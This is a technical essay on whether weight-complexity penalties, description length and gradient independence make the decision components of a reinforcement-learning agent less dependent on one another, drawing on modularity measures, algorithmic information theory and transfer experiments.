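# Whether penalising the complexity of neural-network weights makes an agent's decision components less dependent on one another

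## Decision components, dependence and complexity penalties

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. In reinforcement learning, the network serves as an agent's policy. Its input describes the agent's situation, its output selects an action, and training makes actions that led to reward more likely. Engineers often add a complexity penalty to the loss, usually to keep the network from memorising accidental details of its training data. This penalty is a term that grows with the size, number, precision or information content of the weights. It might also make the agent's internal parts less dependent on one another, though whether it does varies a good deal with how dependence is defined.

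A decision component is a part of a trained agent that computes something the agent needs in order to choose an action. For example, an agent might move around a four-by-four grid that holds two keys. It receives the position of each key relative to its own and a signal that identifies the key to fetch, and at every step it moves left, right, up or down. If one group of neurons produces the scores for left and right, and another group produces the scores for up and down, each group is a decision component. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained policies on such a grid and found a component for each axis of movement. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, used a finer division, with one decision mechanism for every available action.

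Separable components would be easier to inspect and repair. If the agent keeps overshooting to the right, an engineer would like to examine the horizontal component alone, retrain or replace it, and still trust the vertical component afterwards. Chang and colleagues give the example of a burrito kitchen where one cook heats tortillas, one adds meat and one wraps. When bad meat makes customers ill, the cook who adds meat should change, but the angry reviews should not change the other two cooks' habits, because their skills are also used for quesadillas. Herbert Simon made a similar point about complex systems in general, using the term "near-decomposability". *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites this idea as a theoretical reason to look for modules, since a system built from them can adapt in one place without upsetting the rest. Soligo and colleagues also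 argue that explaining a network neuron by neuron scales poorly, because large networks have too many neurons and a single neuron rarely means much in isolation.

### Four kinds of dependence

Two components can depend on each other through connections between them, information shared by their weights, or correlated outputs or errors. They can also be dependent in the sense that altering one makes the other lose its function.

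Connections are the easiest to count. In the grid agent, a weight that links a horizontal neuron to a vertical neuron gives activity in one component a direct route into the other. The standard summary of such wiring is a graph measure, Q. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, describes it as the number of links inside groups minus the number one would expect if links fell at random, up to a constant factor. For a network with weighted connections it reads

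$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of the connections at neuron $i$, $m$ is the total over the whole network, and $\delta$ equals 1 if the two neurons belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The comparison with chance matters. As Newman points out, anyone who merely minimised the links between groups could put every node into one group and reach zero.

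A Q of 0 means no more grouping than chance would produce. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, which introduced the measure, gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for networks with strong communities. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) notes that the best division of a random graph can also score high, so Q needs to be compared with a baseline. Soligo and colleagues found that a common algorithm for maximising Q divides their neural-network policies in the wrong places, because input neurons connect to so much of the next layer and all connections run between adjacent layers.

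Shared information is a different matter, and it needs no wire at all. Suppose the horizontal component subtracts the agent's column from the key's column and steps in the direction of the difference, and the vertical component does exactly the same with rows. Anyone who has written down the weights of one can describe the other in a few words: "the same again, for rows". Algorithmic mutual information measures this saving. With $K(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) gives it as

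$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y)$$

and treats two mechanisms as independent when the saving vanishes. The measure applies to single objects, which is why Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, put it in place of statistical dependence for cases with only one observation of each thing. A single trained agent is such a case, with one set of horizontal weights and one set of vertical weights. The drawback is that no general procedure can compute $K$, so in practice researchers fall back on bounds and substitutes.

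Correlation between outputs depends on both the agent and its surroundings. If the keys always lie on the up-right diagonal, the scores for "right" and "up" will rise and fall together even in an agent whose two components share nothing. If the keys are scattered, the correlation disappears, though no weight has changed. Errors can also correlate, because when the signal that identifies the target key is noisy, both components favour the wrong key on the same occasions. Total correlation is the general measure of dependence among several variables, and it is zero only when all of them are independent.

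The last kind of dependence is functional, and engineers who want to repair an agent care about it most. The test is to ablate one component, such as the horizontal one, and check whether the agent still reaches the right row. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, list this "separate modifiability" among the properties of a functional module, along with restricted access to outside information and a response to only certain kinds of input. Neuroscientists ask for more than one such test, looking for a double dissociation in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Some functional dependence comes from the task itself. In the key-fetching policies of Soligo and colleagues, both components used the identity of the target key however strong the penalty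 was, since neither can select the right move without it, so damaging the neurons that carry that signal disables both.

### How the kinds come apart

Separately wired parts of a network do not necessarily function independently. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 59 under a penalty that favours short connections, and obtained three visibly separate modules running in parallel. Removing one module reduced accuracy from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module, because the network relied on the combined output of all three. Separate wiring is therefore poor grounds for expecting that a module can be removed without harm. The result does not show that one function interferes with another, since all three modules served the same function.

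A more direct test comes from networks that researchers built in two halves. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, gave each half its own handwritten digit and asked the network to return one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or even alike. Each half needs only one bit from the other. If each half has full internal wiring and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between halves exists, then

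$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so Q runs from 0 to a ceiling of 0.5. On two of their three measures, the halves began to specialise in their own digits only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remain. The third measure rose earlier, but not substantially until about 0.4. The later version, with smaller halves and a revised set of measures, gave the same picture: weak specialisation at values of Q that a network scientist would call very modular. Both versions use a toy task, and the thresholds will differ elsewhere. But moderately sparse wiring plainly left room for thorough functional mixing.

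Two functions can also share most of their neurons and still be partly separable. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with a smooth, saturating activation function (tanh), most neurons took part in both of these tasks, and ablating groups of neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. The researchers then looked for directions in the space of joint activity, each a weighted mixture of many neurons. Ablating sets of directions gave a score of 0.37 when they allowed only a rotation of the space and 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear map. Counting shared neurons would have missed this separation. It is weaker than in networks with another activation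 function (softplus), which scored 0.59 to 0.73, and an engineer can use it only after learning the right directions.

### Penalties on the weights

A penalty enters training as an addition to the loss: the optimiser minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The two most common penalties, L1 and L2, add up the weights' absolute values and their squares:

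$$L_1 = \sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad L_2 = \sum_i w_i^2$$

L2 is closely related to weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A third penalty, L0, simply counts the weights that are not zero:

$$L_0 = \#\{i : w_i \neq 0\}$$

The number of nonzero weights changes in whole steps, so penalising it directly gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, avoided this problem by using random gates to switch weights on or off. Training can smoothly adjust the probability that each gate is open.

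These penalties can favour different arrangements of weights. Suppose a signal needs a total strength of 2, and the network can carry it on one connection of weight 2 or on two connections of weight 1. The L1 penalty is 2 either way. The L2 penalty is 4 for the single connection and 2 for the pair, so it favours spreading the signal out. The L0 penalty is 1 for the single connection and 2 for the pair, so it favours concentrating the signal. On this arithmetic alone, L2 does not tend to remove links between components and may even add weak ones. Under all three formulas, a connection inside the horizontal component also adds the same penalty as one of equal weight that crosses into the vertical component.

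A connection cost tries to supply the missing distinction through geometry. Liu and colleagues give every neuron a position and charge for length:

$$\ell = \sum_{ij} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|, \qquad d_{ij} = A\,|x_i - x_j| + y_*$$

Here $x_i$ is a neuron's position within its layer, $y_*$ is the spacing between layers and $A$ sets how much sideways distance matters. With $A = 0$, every connection has the same length and the formula reduces to L1. With $A$ above zero, the penalty is lower when neurons that work together are close together, and the algorithm occasionally swaps the positions of two neurons during training if the swap lowers the penalty. Soligo and colleagues use a variant with a logarithm, which penalises one strong connection less than two weak ones with the same total. Neither version specifies where one component ends and the next begins. Groups separate only to the extent that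 the task can be done without long connections.

The remaining penalty is based on the amount of information in the weights. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights and then the network's remaining errors, and the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. If the sender codes every weight to the same fine precision under a bell curve of fixed width, the length of the weights' part of the message is proportional to the sum of their squares, which is the penalty used in ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp called this approach crude. It accounts for the size of each weight but ignores how precisely that weight must be specified for the network to work well.

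Their remedy was to make each weight a probability distribution. Before training, sender and receiver agree on a prior $P$; training produces a distribution $Q$ for each weight (no relation to the graph measure), and the cost of that weight is the divergence between the two:

$$G(P,Q) = \int Q(w)\,\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\,dw$$

A weight whose distribution matches the prior takes no bits to encode. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two weights that both have mean 0.5. If the network tolerates a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first weight but only 0.01 in the second, the first takes about 0.6 bits and the second about 6.1. L1 and L2, applied to the means, penalise both weights equally. Imprecise weights take few bits because of a coding trick called "bits back". The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from $Q$. Once the receiver has the outputs, it can rerun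 the learning, reconstruct $Q$ and recover those random bits, so they do not count towards the message. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the idea first to Wallace in 1990.

Hinton and van Camp tried the method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. On a scale where guessing the average scores 1, the error on new molecules was 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 from carefully tuned weight decay and far better than the 0.967 with no penalty. However, the shortest total description belonged to a useless network, with an error of about 1.0, in which all the weights but one were equal and negative. Fully minimising the description length can therefore leave an agent with no separate decision components. To avoid this outcome, the researchers had to start the penalty at a twentieth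 of its full strength and raise it gradually.

The 1993 paper also hints at a link between penalising complexity and independence. Its method assumes that the noise in each weight is independent of the noise in the others, and it overestimates the information in the weights when that is false. Training should therefore favour networks in which one weight can vary slightly without a matching change in another. If that held between the horizontal and vertical weights of the grid agent, it would be a modest, local form of separate modifiability. Hinton and van Camp were still running simulations to see whether training had this effect. Their exact calculation covered networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later extended this kind of loss to most architectures.

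### Supervising the complexity of behaviour

A designer can also leave the weights alone and supervise the complexity of what the agent does. One way is to train the policy $\pi$ to earn reward while staying near a simpler reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \alpha\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $D$ is a divergence between the two policies' action probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the price of departing from the reference. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) takes this approach with two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs, one of which learns a compressed policy while the other steps in where the compressed policy would pick the wrong action. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) the reference is simpler because it receives less information. If the designer hides the identity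 of the target key from the grid agent's reference policy, that policy can learn only what helps on average across both keys, and the full policy pays for whatever it does differently.

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) subtracts from the reward a measure of how complex the agent's action sequences are. Behaviour that is simple in this sense need not come from simple weights or separate components. The penalty may even make components more dependent on one another. If regular patterns of moves are penalised less, vertical moves are penalised less when they can be predicted from the horizontal moves before them, which raises the statistical dependence between the two.

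### How well L1 and L2 stand in for description length

Most engineers who want simple weights use L1 or L2 penalties, but Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that these do not really shorten the description of a network. A small weight can carry a lot of information in its decimal places, and in principle a single weight could encode an entire body of text. They encode each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) gets a shorter code than the smaller weight 0.02234 (1117/50,000). The encoding also includes the number of units, their types and the connections. Minimum description length (MDL) training then minimises the length of the encoded network plus the length of the data when encoded using the network's predictions.

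The experiments trained networks to predict each next symbol in six formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules. One language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's; others consist of balanced brackets, nested sums or a tiny fragment of English. For each language, the researchers had a "golden" network that already reproduced the true probabilities. They started the search from that network and checked whether the search kept it under each penalty, since a sound objective should never replace a perfect solution with a worse one. In the first experiment, a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the better ones, could change both wiring and weights. Each cell below gives the final network's length in bits and its percentage deviation from the best possible score on test strings.

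| Language | Golden network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, capped size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 139 | 139; 0.1% | 460; 0.2% | 600; 11.4% | 430; 13.0% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241; 0.0% | 366; 0.1% | 602; 3.2% | 736; 0.6% |
| One bracket type | 113 | 113; 0.1% | 753; 7.5% | 1140; 10.7% | 353; 15.1% |
| Two bracket types | 579 | 327; 2.0% | 1629; 16.1% | 2248; 21.3% | 1757; 12.5% |
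| Nested sums | 967 | 431; −0.4% | 1268; 1.0% | 1200; 1.4% | 3004; 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414; 2.0% | 1215; 12.6% | 1330; 21.0% | 2625; 39.4% |

Under L1 and L2, the search moved away from the perfect (golden) network in every language and ended with a longer one, which fitted the training strings better and the test strings worse. With two bracket types, both penalties did worse than a size limit with no penalty. Under MDL, the search kept the three shortest golden networks and compressed the three longer ones. The compressed networks for two bracket types and for toy English were no longer perfect, and the toy-English network gave zero probability to some correct symbols.

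Part of the damage arose because the networks could add units, and a new unit with tiny weights adds almost nothing to the L1 or L2 penalty. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the wiring and let only weights and biases change, the test deviation for one bracket type shrank to 1.1% under L1 and 1.2% under L2, compared with 0.1% under MDL, and for the two counting languages it almost vanished. In a third experiment they used gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, on the three languages whose golden networks allow it. L1 and L2 again pulled the weights away from the perfect solution and worsened the test score. They could not include MDL because its code length has no gradient, which is also the main obstacle to using it on agents of any substantial size.

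These networks are very small, and nobody measured how far their parts depended on one another. The results are still relevant because, with one bracket type, L2 limited the squared weights while the network's description grew to ten times its original length. Testing whether weight decay separates an agent's components therefore gives evidence about small weights but doesn't show what a shorter description would have done.

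## Proofs about shared description length and shared training signals

Suppose an engineer could penalise the true description length of an agent's weights, which L1 and L2 do not measure. The effect on the information that two components share would then follow from the identity for algorithmic mutual information, which can also be written in a second way:

$$I(x:y) \;\stackrel{+}{=}\; K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y) \;\stackrel{+}{=}\; K(y) - K(y \mid x^*)$$

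Here $x^*$ is the shortest program that prints component $x$, and $K(y \mid x^*)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints component $y$ with $x^*$ as its input. The plus sign over the equals sign means that the two sides are equal up to a constant that depends on the programming language but not on $x$ or $y$. The right-hand form is the number of bits that knowing $x^*$ saves in describing $y$, and the saving is the same in the other direction. This symmetry holds for individual objects, with no probabilities involved, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls remarkable. Kolmogorov and Levin first proved it, for a slightly different version of $K$ and with a logarithmic error term.

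No program has a negative length, so the saving on $y$ cannot exceed $K(y)$, and by symmetry it cannot exceed $K(x)$ either:

$$I(x:y) \;\stackrel{+}{\le}\; \min\big(K(x),\,K(y)\big)$$

Compressing either component therefore limits how much information the two can share. If the vertical component of the grid agent shrinks to 200 bits, it shares at most about 200 bits with the horizontal component, however long the horizontal component is. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. This looks like copying until we learn that the digits are those of π. A short program can print them, so the two strings share little information, even though they are identical.

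A penalty can lower the ceiling on how much description length two components share without reducing the amount they actually share. Suppose two components of 1,000 bits each share 400 bits, and a penalty removes 500 unshared bits from each. The ceiling falls from 1,000 bits to 500, but the components still share 400 bits, which is now 80% of each instead of 40%.

### Two designs for the same agent

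Suppose two designs for the grid agent perform equally well. In design A, both components contain the same 400-bit routine for turning a relative position into a direction. In design B, the components use unrelated routines, and each component is 50 bits longer than in design A.

| Length in bits | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal component | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Vertical component | 1,000 | 1,050 |
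| Sum of the two | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Joint description | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| Shared information | 400 | 0 |

A penalty on the joint description favours design A by 500 bits, and a penalty on the sum favours it by 100 bits, so both penalties select the agent with the dependent components.

The summed penalty exceeds the joint penalty by exactly the shared information, since the identity rearranges to $K(x) + K(y) = K(x,y) + I(x:y)$. Design B would win under the summed penalty if each of its components took fewer than 1,000 bits, but under the joint penalty only if each took fewer than 800. An engineer who wants separate components should therefore penalise each one individually. Reuse then no longer lowers the penalty, although independence itself doesn't lower it either.

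L1 and L2 penalties sum a term for each weight, so two copies of a routine in separate components are penalised twice, as under the summed penalty. But a network can also keep a single copy in neurons that feed both components, and then the routine's weights count once. If the extra connections add less to the penalty than a second copy would, a weight penalty can favour the shared copy. Sharing makes repair harder, because an engineer can edit one of two identical copies without changing the other, but any edit to a shared copy affects both components.

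Program-writing systems give some idea of how strongly compression encourages reuse. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that solves programming tasks, then looks for common pieces among its solutions. It minimises the combined length of a library of routines and the programs rewritten to use it. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) applies a similar objective to collections of competition programs. With a larger search budget, the programs used each library routine about five times on average. Minimising description length also minimised the number of tokens and a standard measure of branching, but minimising either of those did not minimise description length. Compression produced the kind of sharing seen in design A, although in programs rather than neural networks.

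Programmers usually regard a shared library as good modular design, and algorithmic information theory can accommodate that view by conditioning on the shared code. Given the 400-bit routine $r$, each component of design A takes another 600 bits to describe and the pair takes 1,200, so $I(x:y \mid r) = 0$. An engineer who trusts the routine can treat the rest of the two components as independent. Janzing and Schölkopf reason similarly about genomes. Two unrelated people have very similar DNA because both are human, but given a description of the human genome, any further overlap between two people's DNA suggests that they are related.

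Two components can share information without containing a common routine that someone could extract. Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, describe a random line and a random point on it, in a finite plane where each coordinate takes $n$ bits. The line takes $2n$ bits, for its slope and intercept, and the point also takes $2n$. Given the line, the point needs only $n$ more bits, so the pair takes $3n$ and the two share $2n + 2n - 3n = n$ bits, although their descriptions need not have any number in common. They also cite a construction by Gács and Körner in which the longest string recoverable from either of two objects is much shorter than the information they share. An engineer who finds no common routine in two components therefore can't conclude that they are independent.

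Shared description length can also diverge from statistical dependence, and Janzing and Schölkopf quote a bound on how far. If a computable distribution $P$ generates the two strings, then, up to constants,

$$I(X;Y) - K(P) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[I(x:y)\big] \;\le\; I(X;Y) + 2K(P)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is ordinary statistical mutual information and $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest program for the probabilities. When $P$ is simple, the two notions nearly agree. For trained weights, $P$ reflects the architecture, the data and the training procedure, so the gap could be large. If every training run ended with the same weights in both components, the weights would have no statistical dependence, because neither set ever varies, but each component would give away the other completely.

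### When separate components are the shortest description

Compression favours separation when the problem itself consists of unrelated mechanisms. Janzing and Schölkopf make this a condition for accepting a causal explanation of data:

$$K\big(P(X_1,\dots,X_n)\big) \;\stackrel{+}{=}\; \sum_j K\big(P(X_j \mid PA_j)\big)$$

where $PA_j$ stands for the direct causes of $X_j$. In words, the shortest description of the whole system is a list of its mechanisms, each described on its own. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) adds that mechanisms independent in this sense neither inform nor influence one another, although the variables they produce are often correlated.

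One of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples can be restated with a switch and a meter. The switch $X$ is at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the meter shows $\mu + \lambda X$ plus noise of width $\sigma$. A description that follows the causal order needs almost no information for the switch, and for the meter it needs the three numbers $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$. A description that starts with the meter needs all three numbers for the two-humped distribution of readings, then needs $\mu$ and $\lambda/\sigma^2$ again for the rule that guesses the switch from a reading. This repetition makes the total longer by $K(\mu) + K(\lambda/\sigma^2)$ bits, which are the bits that the two parts of the backward description share. A summed penalty would therefore favour the division that matches the real mechanisms, while a joint penalty could not distinguish between the divisions, because both describe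 the same distribution. Janzing and Schölkopf also prove that, up to a constant, the longer total is never more than twice the shorter, which limits the advantage of the summed penalty.

For an agent, the answer therefore depends on the world it acts in. If sideways movement depended on worn wheels and vertical movement on a lift with a weak motor, the two rules would have little in common, and a compact agent could well keep them separate. The key-fetching grid has the same rule for both axes, so a compact agent should exploit the repetition. Janzing and Schölkopf find the same problem in processes that follow one fixed rule over time, where independence "fails spectacularly" because the mechanism is the same at every step.

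Another limitation is that the condition concerns distributions that nature produces, not trained weights. It would apply to a trained policy only if the policy represented the mechanisms in question and training found something close to the shortest description. The theory implies neither, and the experiments of Abudy and colleagues give reason to doubt that training with L1 or L2 regularisation finds such a description.

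### Independent weights need independent gradients

Everything so far concerns the finished agent. But components that start out separate can also become linked through the feedback that trains them. Chang and colleagues set out to prove when this happens.

Each action's decision mechanism takes the agent's situation and returns a "bid". A fixed selection rule then picks an action from the bids. In a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, the bid is the probability of the action. In an action-value method, it is a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that would follow the action. After the agent acts, a credit-assignment rule turns the record of what happened into gradients, which determine how each mechanism changes.

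Chang and colleagues define static modularity as algorithmic independence between every pair of mechanisms $f^k$ and $f^j$ at one moment, and dynamic modularity as independence after each update, given what came before it:

$$I\big(f^{k} : f^{j}\big) \stackrel{+}{=} 0 \qquad\qquad I\big(f^{k,\,i+1} : f^{j,\,i+1} \mid \mathbf{x}^i, \mathbf{f}^i\big) \stackrel{+}{=} 0$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^i$ is the record of experience at iteration $i$ and $\mathbf{f}^i$ is the full set of mechanisms before the update. Two mechanisms that learn from the same experience will both reflect it. Because of the conditioning, the dynamic definition excludes this shared information and counts only the dependence that the update adds.

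Their main theorem is that dynamic modularity holds throughout training if and only if the mechanisms start out independent and every round of gradients satisfies

$$I\big(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{f}\big) \stackrel{+}{=} 0$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient from step $t$. The quantity on the left is the sum of the gradients' separate description lengths minus their joint length, which makes it the algorithmic counterpart of total correlation. Giving each mechanism its own random starting weights is therefore not enough.

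The proof works by induction over updates. Its key fact is that separate processing creates almost no shared information:

$$I\big(f(x) : g(y)\big) \;\stackrel{+}{\le}\; I(x:y) + K(f) + K(g)$$

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the single-function version as the algorithmic form of Shannon's data processing inequality. An update rule such as gradient descent is a short fixed program that combines each mechanism with its own gradient. If the mechanisms and their gradients are independent before the update, the updated mechanisms are also independent.

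Since nobody can compute $K$ in general, Chang and colleagues replaced the condition on gradients with a check on a diagram of the learning algorithm. The diagram has an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that the algorithm computes from it. Two gradients pass the check if the experience and the current weights block every path between them, a property called d-separation. They fail if some hidden quantity inside the credit-assignment rule feeds into both. An engineer can run this check before training, with the following results.

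| Type of method | Hidden quantity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | The sum over all actions that turns scores into probabilities | Fails |
| Action-value, looking several steps ahead | A sum of returns or advantages that several steps use | Fails |
| Action-value, looking one step ahead | The value of the next state, used in one gradient only | Passes if no two steps lead to the same state |

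A method that passes must also give its mechanisms separate weights. Q-learning and SARSA, which are both single-step methods, do so when they store their estimates in a table with a column for each action. The deep Q-network (DQN) does not, because its mechanisms share weights. Among methods for neural networks, Chang and colleagues knew of only one that meets both requirements, the cloned Vickrey society (CVS) from *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They note that other single-step methods would also qualify if they used a separate network for each action. CVS runs an auction at every step. The highest bidder takes its action, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the reward plus the discounted top bid at the next step. The other bidders receive nothing. Each bidder therefore does best by bidding the true Q-value of its action.

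### A softmax policy with a weight penalty

A small calculation shows what the policy-gradient verdict means in practice. An agent has three actions with scores (logits) of 1, 0 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The agent takes action 1, and the outcome is one unit worse than expected, so the advantage $A$ is −1. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the change that a policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ seeks in the logit of the chosen action $c$ and in that of any other action $o$:

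$$\Delta z_c = \eta\,(1 - P_c)\,A \qquad\qquad \Delta z_o = -\eta\, P_o\, A$$

The three logits change by −0.424η, +0.212η and +0.212η, so the components for actions 2 and 3 change even though the agent has found out nothing about either action. The changes always sum to zero, so lowering one logit must raise at least one other. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the same rule as an algorithm, in which every trial of one action changes the parameters of all of them.

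Now let each logit be a weight in its own right and add an L2 penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k z_k^2$. The update for component $k$ becomes

$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,\big[A\,(\mathbb{1}_{k=c} - P_k) - \lambda z_k\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{k=c}$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the changes are −0.524η, +0.212η and +0.212η. The penalty pulls the first logit further towards zero and has no effect on the other two changes. The same goes for any separable penalty, meaning one that is a sum of terms with one term per component, because each term's gradient depends only on that component's weights. The probability $P_k$ still depends on every logit. If the first logit is slightly higher to begin with, the update to the second changes at a rate of $\eta A P_1 P_2$, or −0.122η here, and $\lambda$ does not appear in that expression.

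Over many updates, a penalty can increase the coupling. Without a penalty, the logits might grow to 5, 0 and 0. The same bad outcome would then raise each unchosen logit by only 0.007η, because the agent was very unlikely to choose those actions. If L2 holds the logits at 1, 0 and 0, each unchosen logit rises by 0.212η, about 30 times as much.

A single-step method with separate networks avoids this problem because unchosen actions receive no gradient, but ordinary weight decay still shrinks their weights at every update. At 0.1% per update, the weights of a component left unused for 1,000 updates fall to about 37% of their original values. This change is unintended, but it does not make the components dependent on one another.

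Chang and colleagues did not test any weight penalty, so these conclusions are inferences from their theorem and the update rules. Soligo and colleagues did penalise agents' weights, but not to test this theorem. If an L1 or L0 penalty removed every weight that two components share, the components would at least meet the requirement of separate weights, but the softmax sum would still link their gradients.

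### Experiments on transfer and forgetting

Chang and colleagues compared three algorithms in small worlds that resemble a series of rooms. Each room contains a key for one door. The matching door leads to the next room, and any other door leaves the agent where it is. The agent earns a reward only for opening the right door in the last room. After training, the researchers altered the task so that one decision in the best sequence had to change, and measured how much experience each algorithm needed to adapt.

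CVS represented full dynamic modularity. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, had neither independent gradients nor separate networks. The third algorithm, PPOF, was PPO with a separate network for each action's logit, so its components started independent, but their gradients were not independent. All three used the same underlying code and small networks with two hidden layers of 20 units, and each ran with ten random seeds.

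CVS adapted with less experience than the other two on all nine transfer tasks, though the three had needed similar amounts on the original tasks. The advantage was largest in a chain of three decisions where only the last had to change, with CVS 13.9 times as sample-efficient as PPO and 6.1 times as sample-efficient as PPOF. Plots of the bids suggest that PPOF was slower because errors at the last step disturbed the first two decisions, which had been correct, and the agent had to learn them again. However, CVS took about six hours to process ten million samples, while the others took about three.

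The forgetting test gave a more mixed result. The agent learned a task that required action A and then C, switched to one that required B and then D, and then returned to the first. CVS relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO. PPOF relearned it just as well as CVS, although it had been as slow as PPO to learn the second task. Separate networks were therefore enough to preserve old behaviour, and independent gradients brought no visible benefit. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a theory of when each matters.

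The transfer results fit the theory better, but they don't isolate the effect of independent gradients, because CVS and PPOF also differ in how they learn. CVS learns values through an auction, while PPOF adjusts probabilities. A cleaner comparison would have included an action-value method that uses separate networks and looks several steps ahead, which the theory predicts should adapt less well than CVS. The tasks also involve only two or three decisions each, and they were chosen to need the kind of isolated change that modularity should make easy.

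### How far the assumptions hold

The most serious difficulty is that the condition on gradients may be too easy to satisfy. It requires that the gradients share no information given the experience and the current weights. But a credit-assignment rule is a program that computes the gradients from exactly those inputs. If the program is short, then each gradient has a short description given the inputs, and so do all of them together. The shared information is then zero up to a constant for every method, including policy gradients. For example, the softmax sum adds no information because the record of experience already contains all the bids.

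Chang and colleagues make inconsistent assumptions about the operations inside the credit-assignment rule. Their appendix assumes that these operations are programs of constant length, such as addition and multiplication, which leads to the objection. Their lemma about the diagram assumes that the operations do *not* have constant length. Long, unknown operations could carry hidden information from one gradient to another, but adding up a few scores takes very little code.

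The diagram escapes the objection only if we assume faithfulness, meaning that quantities are independent only when the diagram shows them as separated. Deterministic calculations tend to violate this assumption. In a simple example from *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023), $X$ determines $Y$ exactly, and $Y$ influences $Z$. The diagram has an arrow from $Y$ to $Z$, but anyone who knows $X$ already knows $Y$, so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$. The policy-gradient diagram has the same structure, with the experience and weights as $X$, the softmax sum as $Y$ and a gradient as $Z$. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that when some variables are exact functions of others, generally no diagram captures exactly the independences that hold, and it lists computer programs among the cases where such relations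 occur. This violation comes from the algorithm and occurs whatever the data are, so it is not covered by Chang and colleagues' defence of faithfulness, which is that violations need unusual data.

So the theorem does not firmly establish that policy gradients create shared information. The softmax example shows more directly, without the theorem, that a bad outcome for one action changes the components for the others. Single-step methods are not fully decoupled by that standard either, because the update for the chosen action uses the value of the next state, which may come from another action's component. But they leave the components for unchosen actions unchanged, and this advantage may be all the transfer experiments needed.

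An agent that is still exploring often violates the requirement that no two steps lead to the same state, though Chang and colleagues treat violations as exceptional. In their rooms task, choosing two wrong doors in a row leads back to the same state both times, and on the grid, an agent that steps left, right and left again enters the same cell twice. The best sequences in their tasks contain no such repeats, so the single-step result applies most reliably once the agent has learned what to do.

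Even where the theorem applies, it covers only one update at a time. Chang and colleagues expect mechanisms to become dependent over many updates, because an agent's parts must learn to work together. All the statements also hold only up to constants, for strings of growing length, but a trained network is a single string of fixed length. Changing the programming language could shift each description length by hundreds of bits, so design A's 400 shared bits mean little until someone specifies the language. Janzing and Schölkopf decline to set a threshold for calling two particular strings dependent, because the threshold would depend on context.

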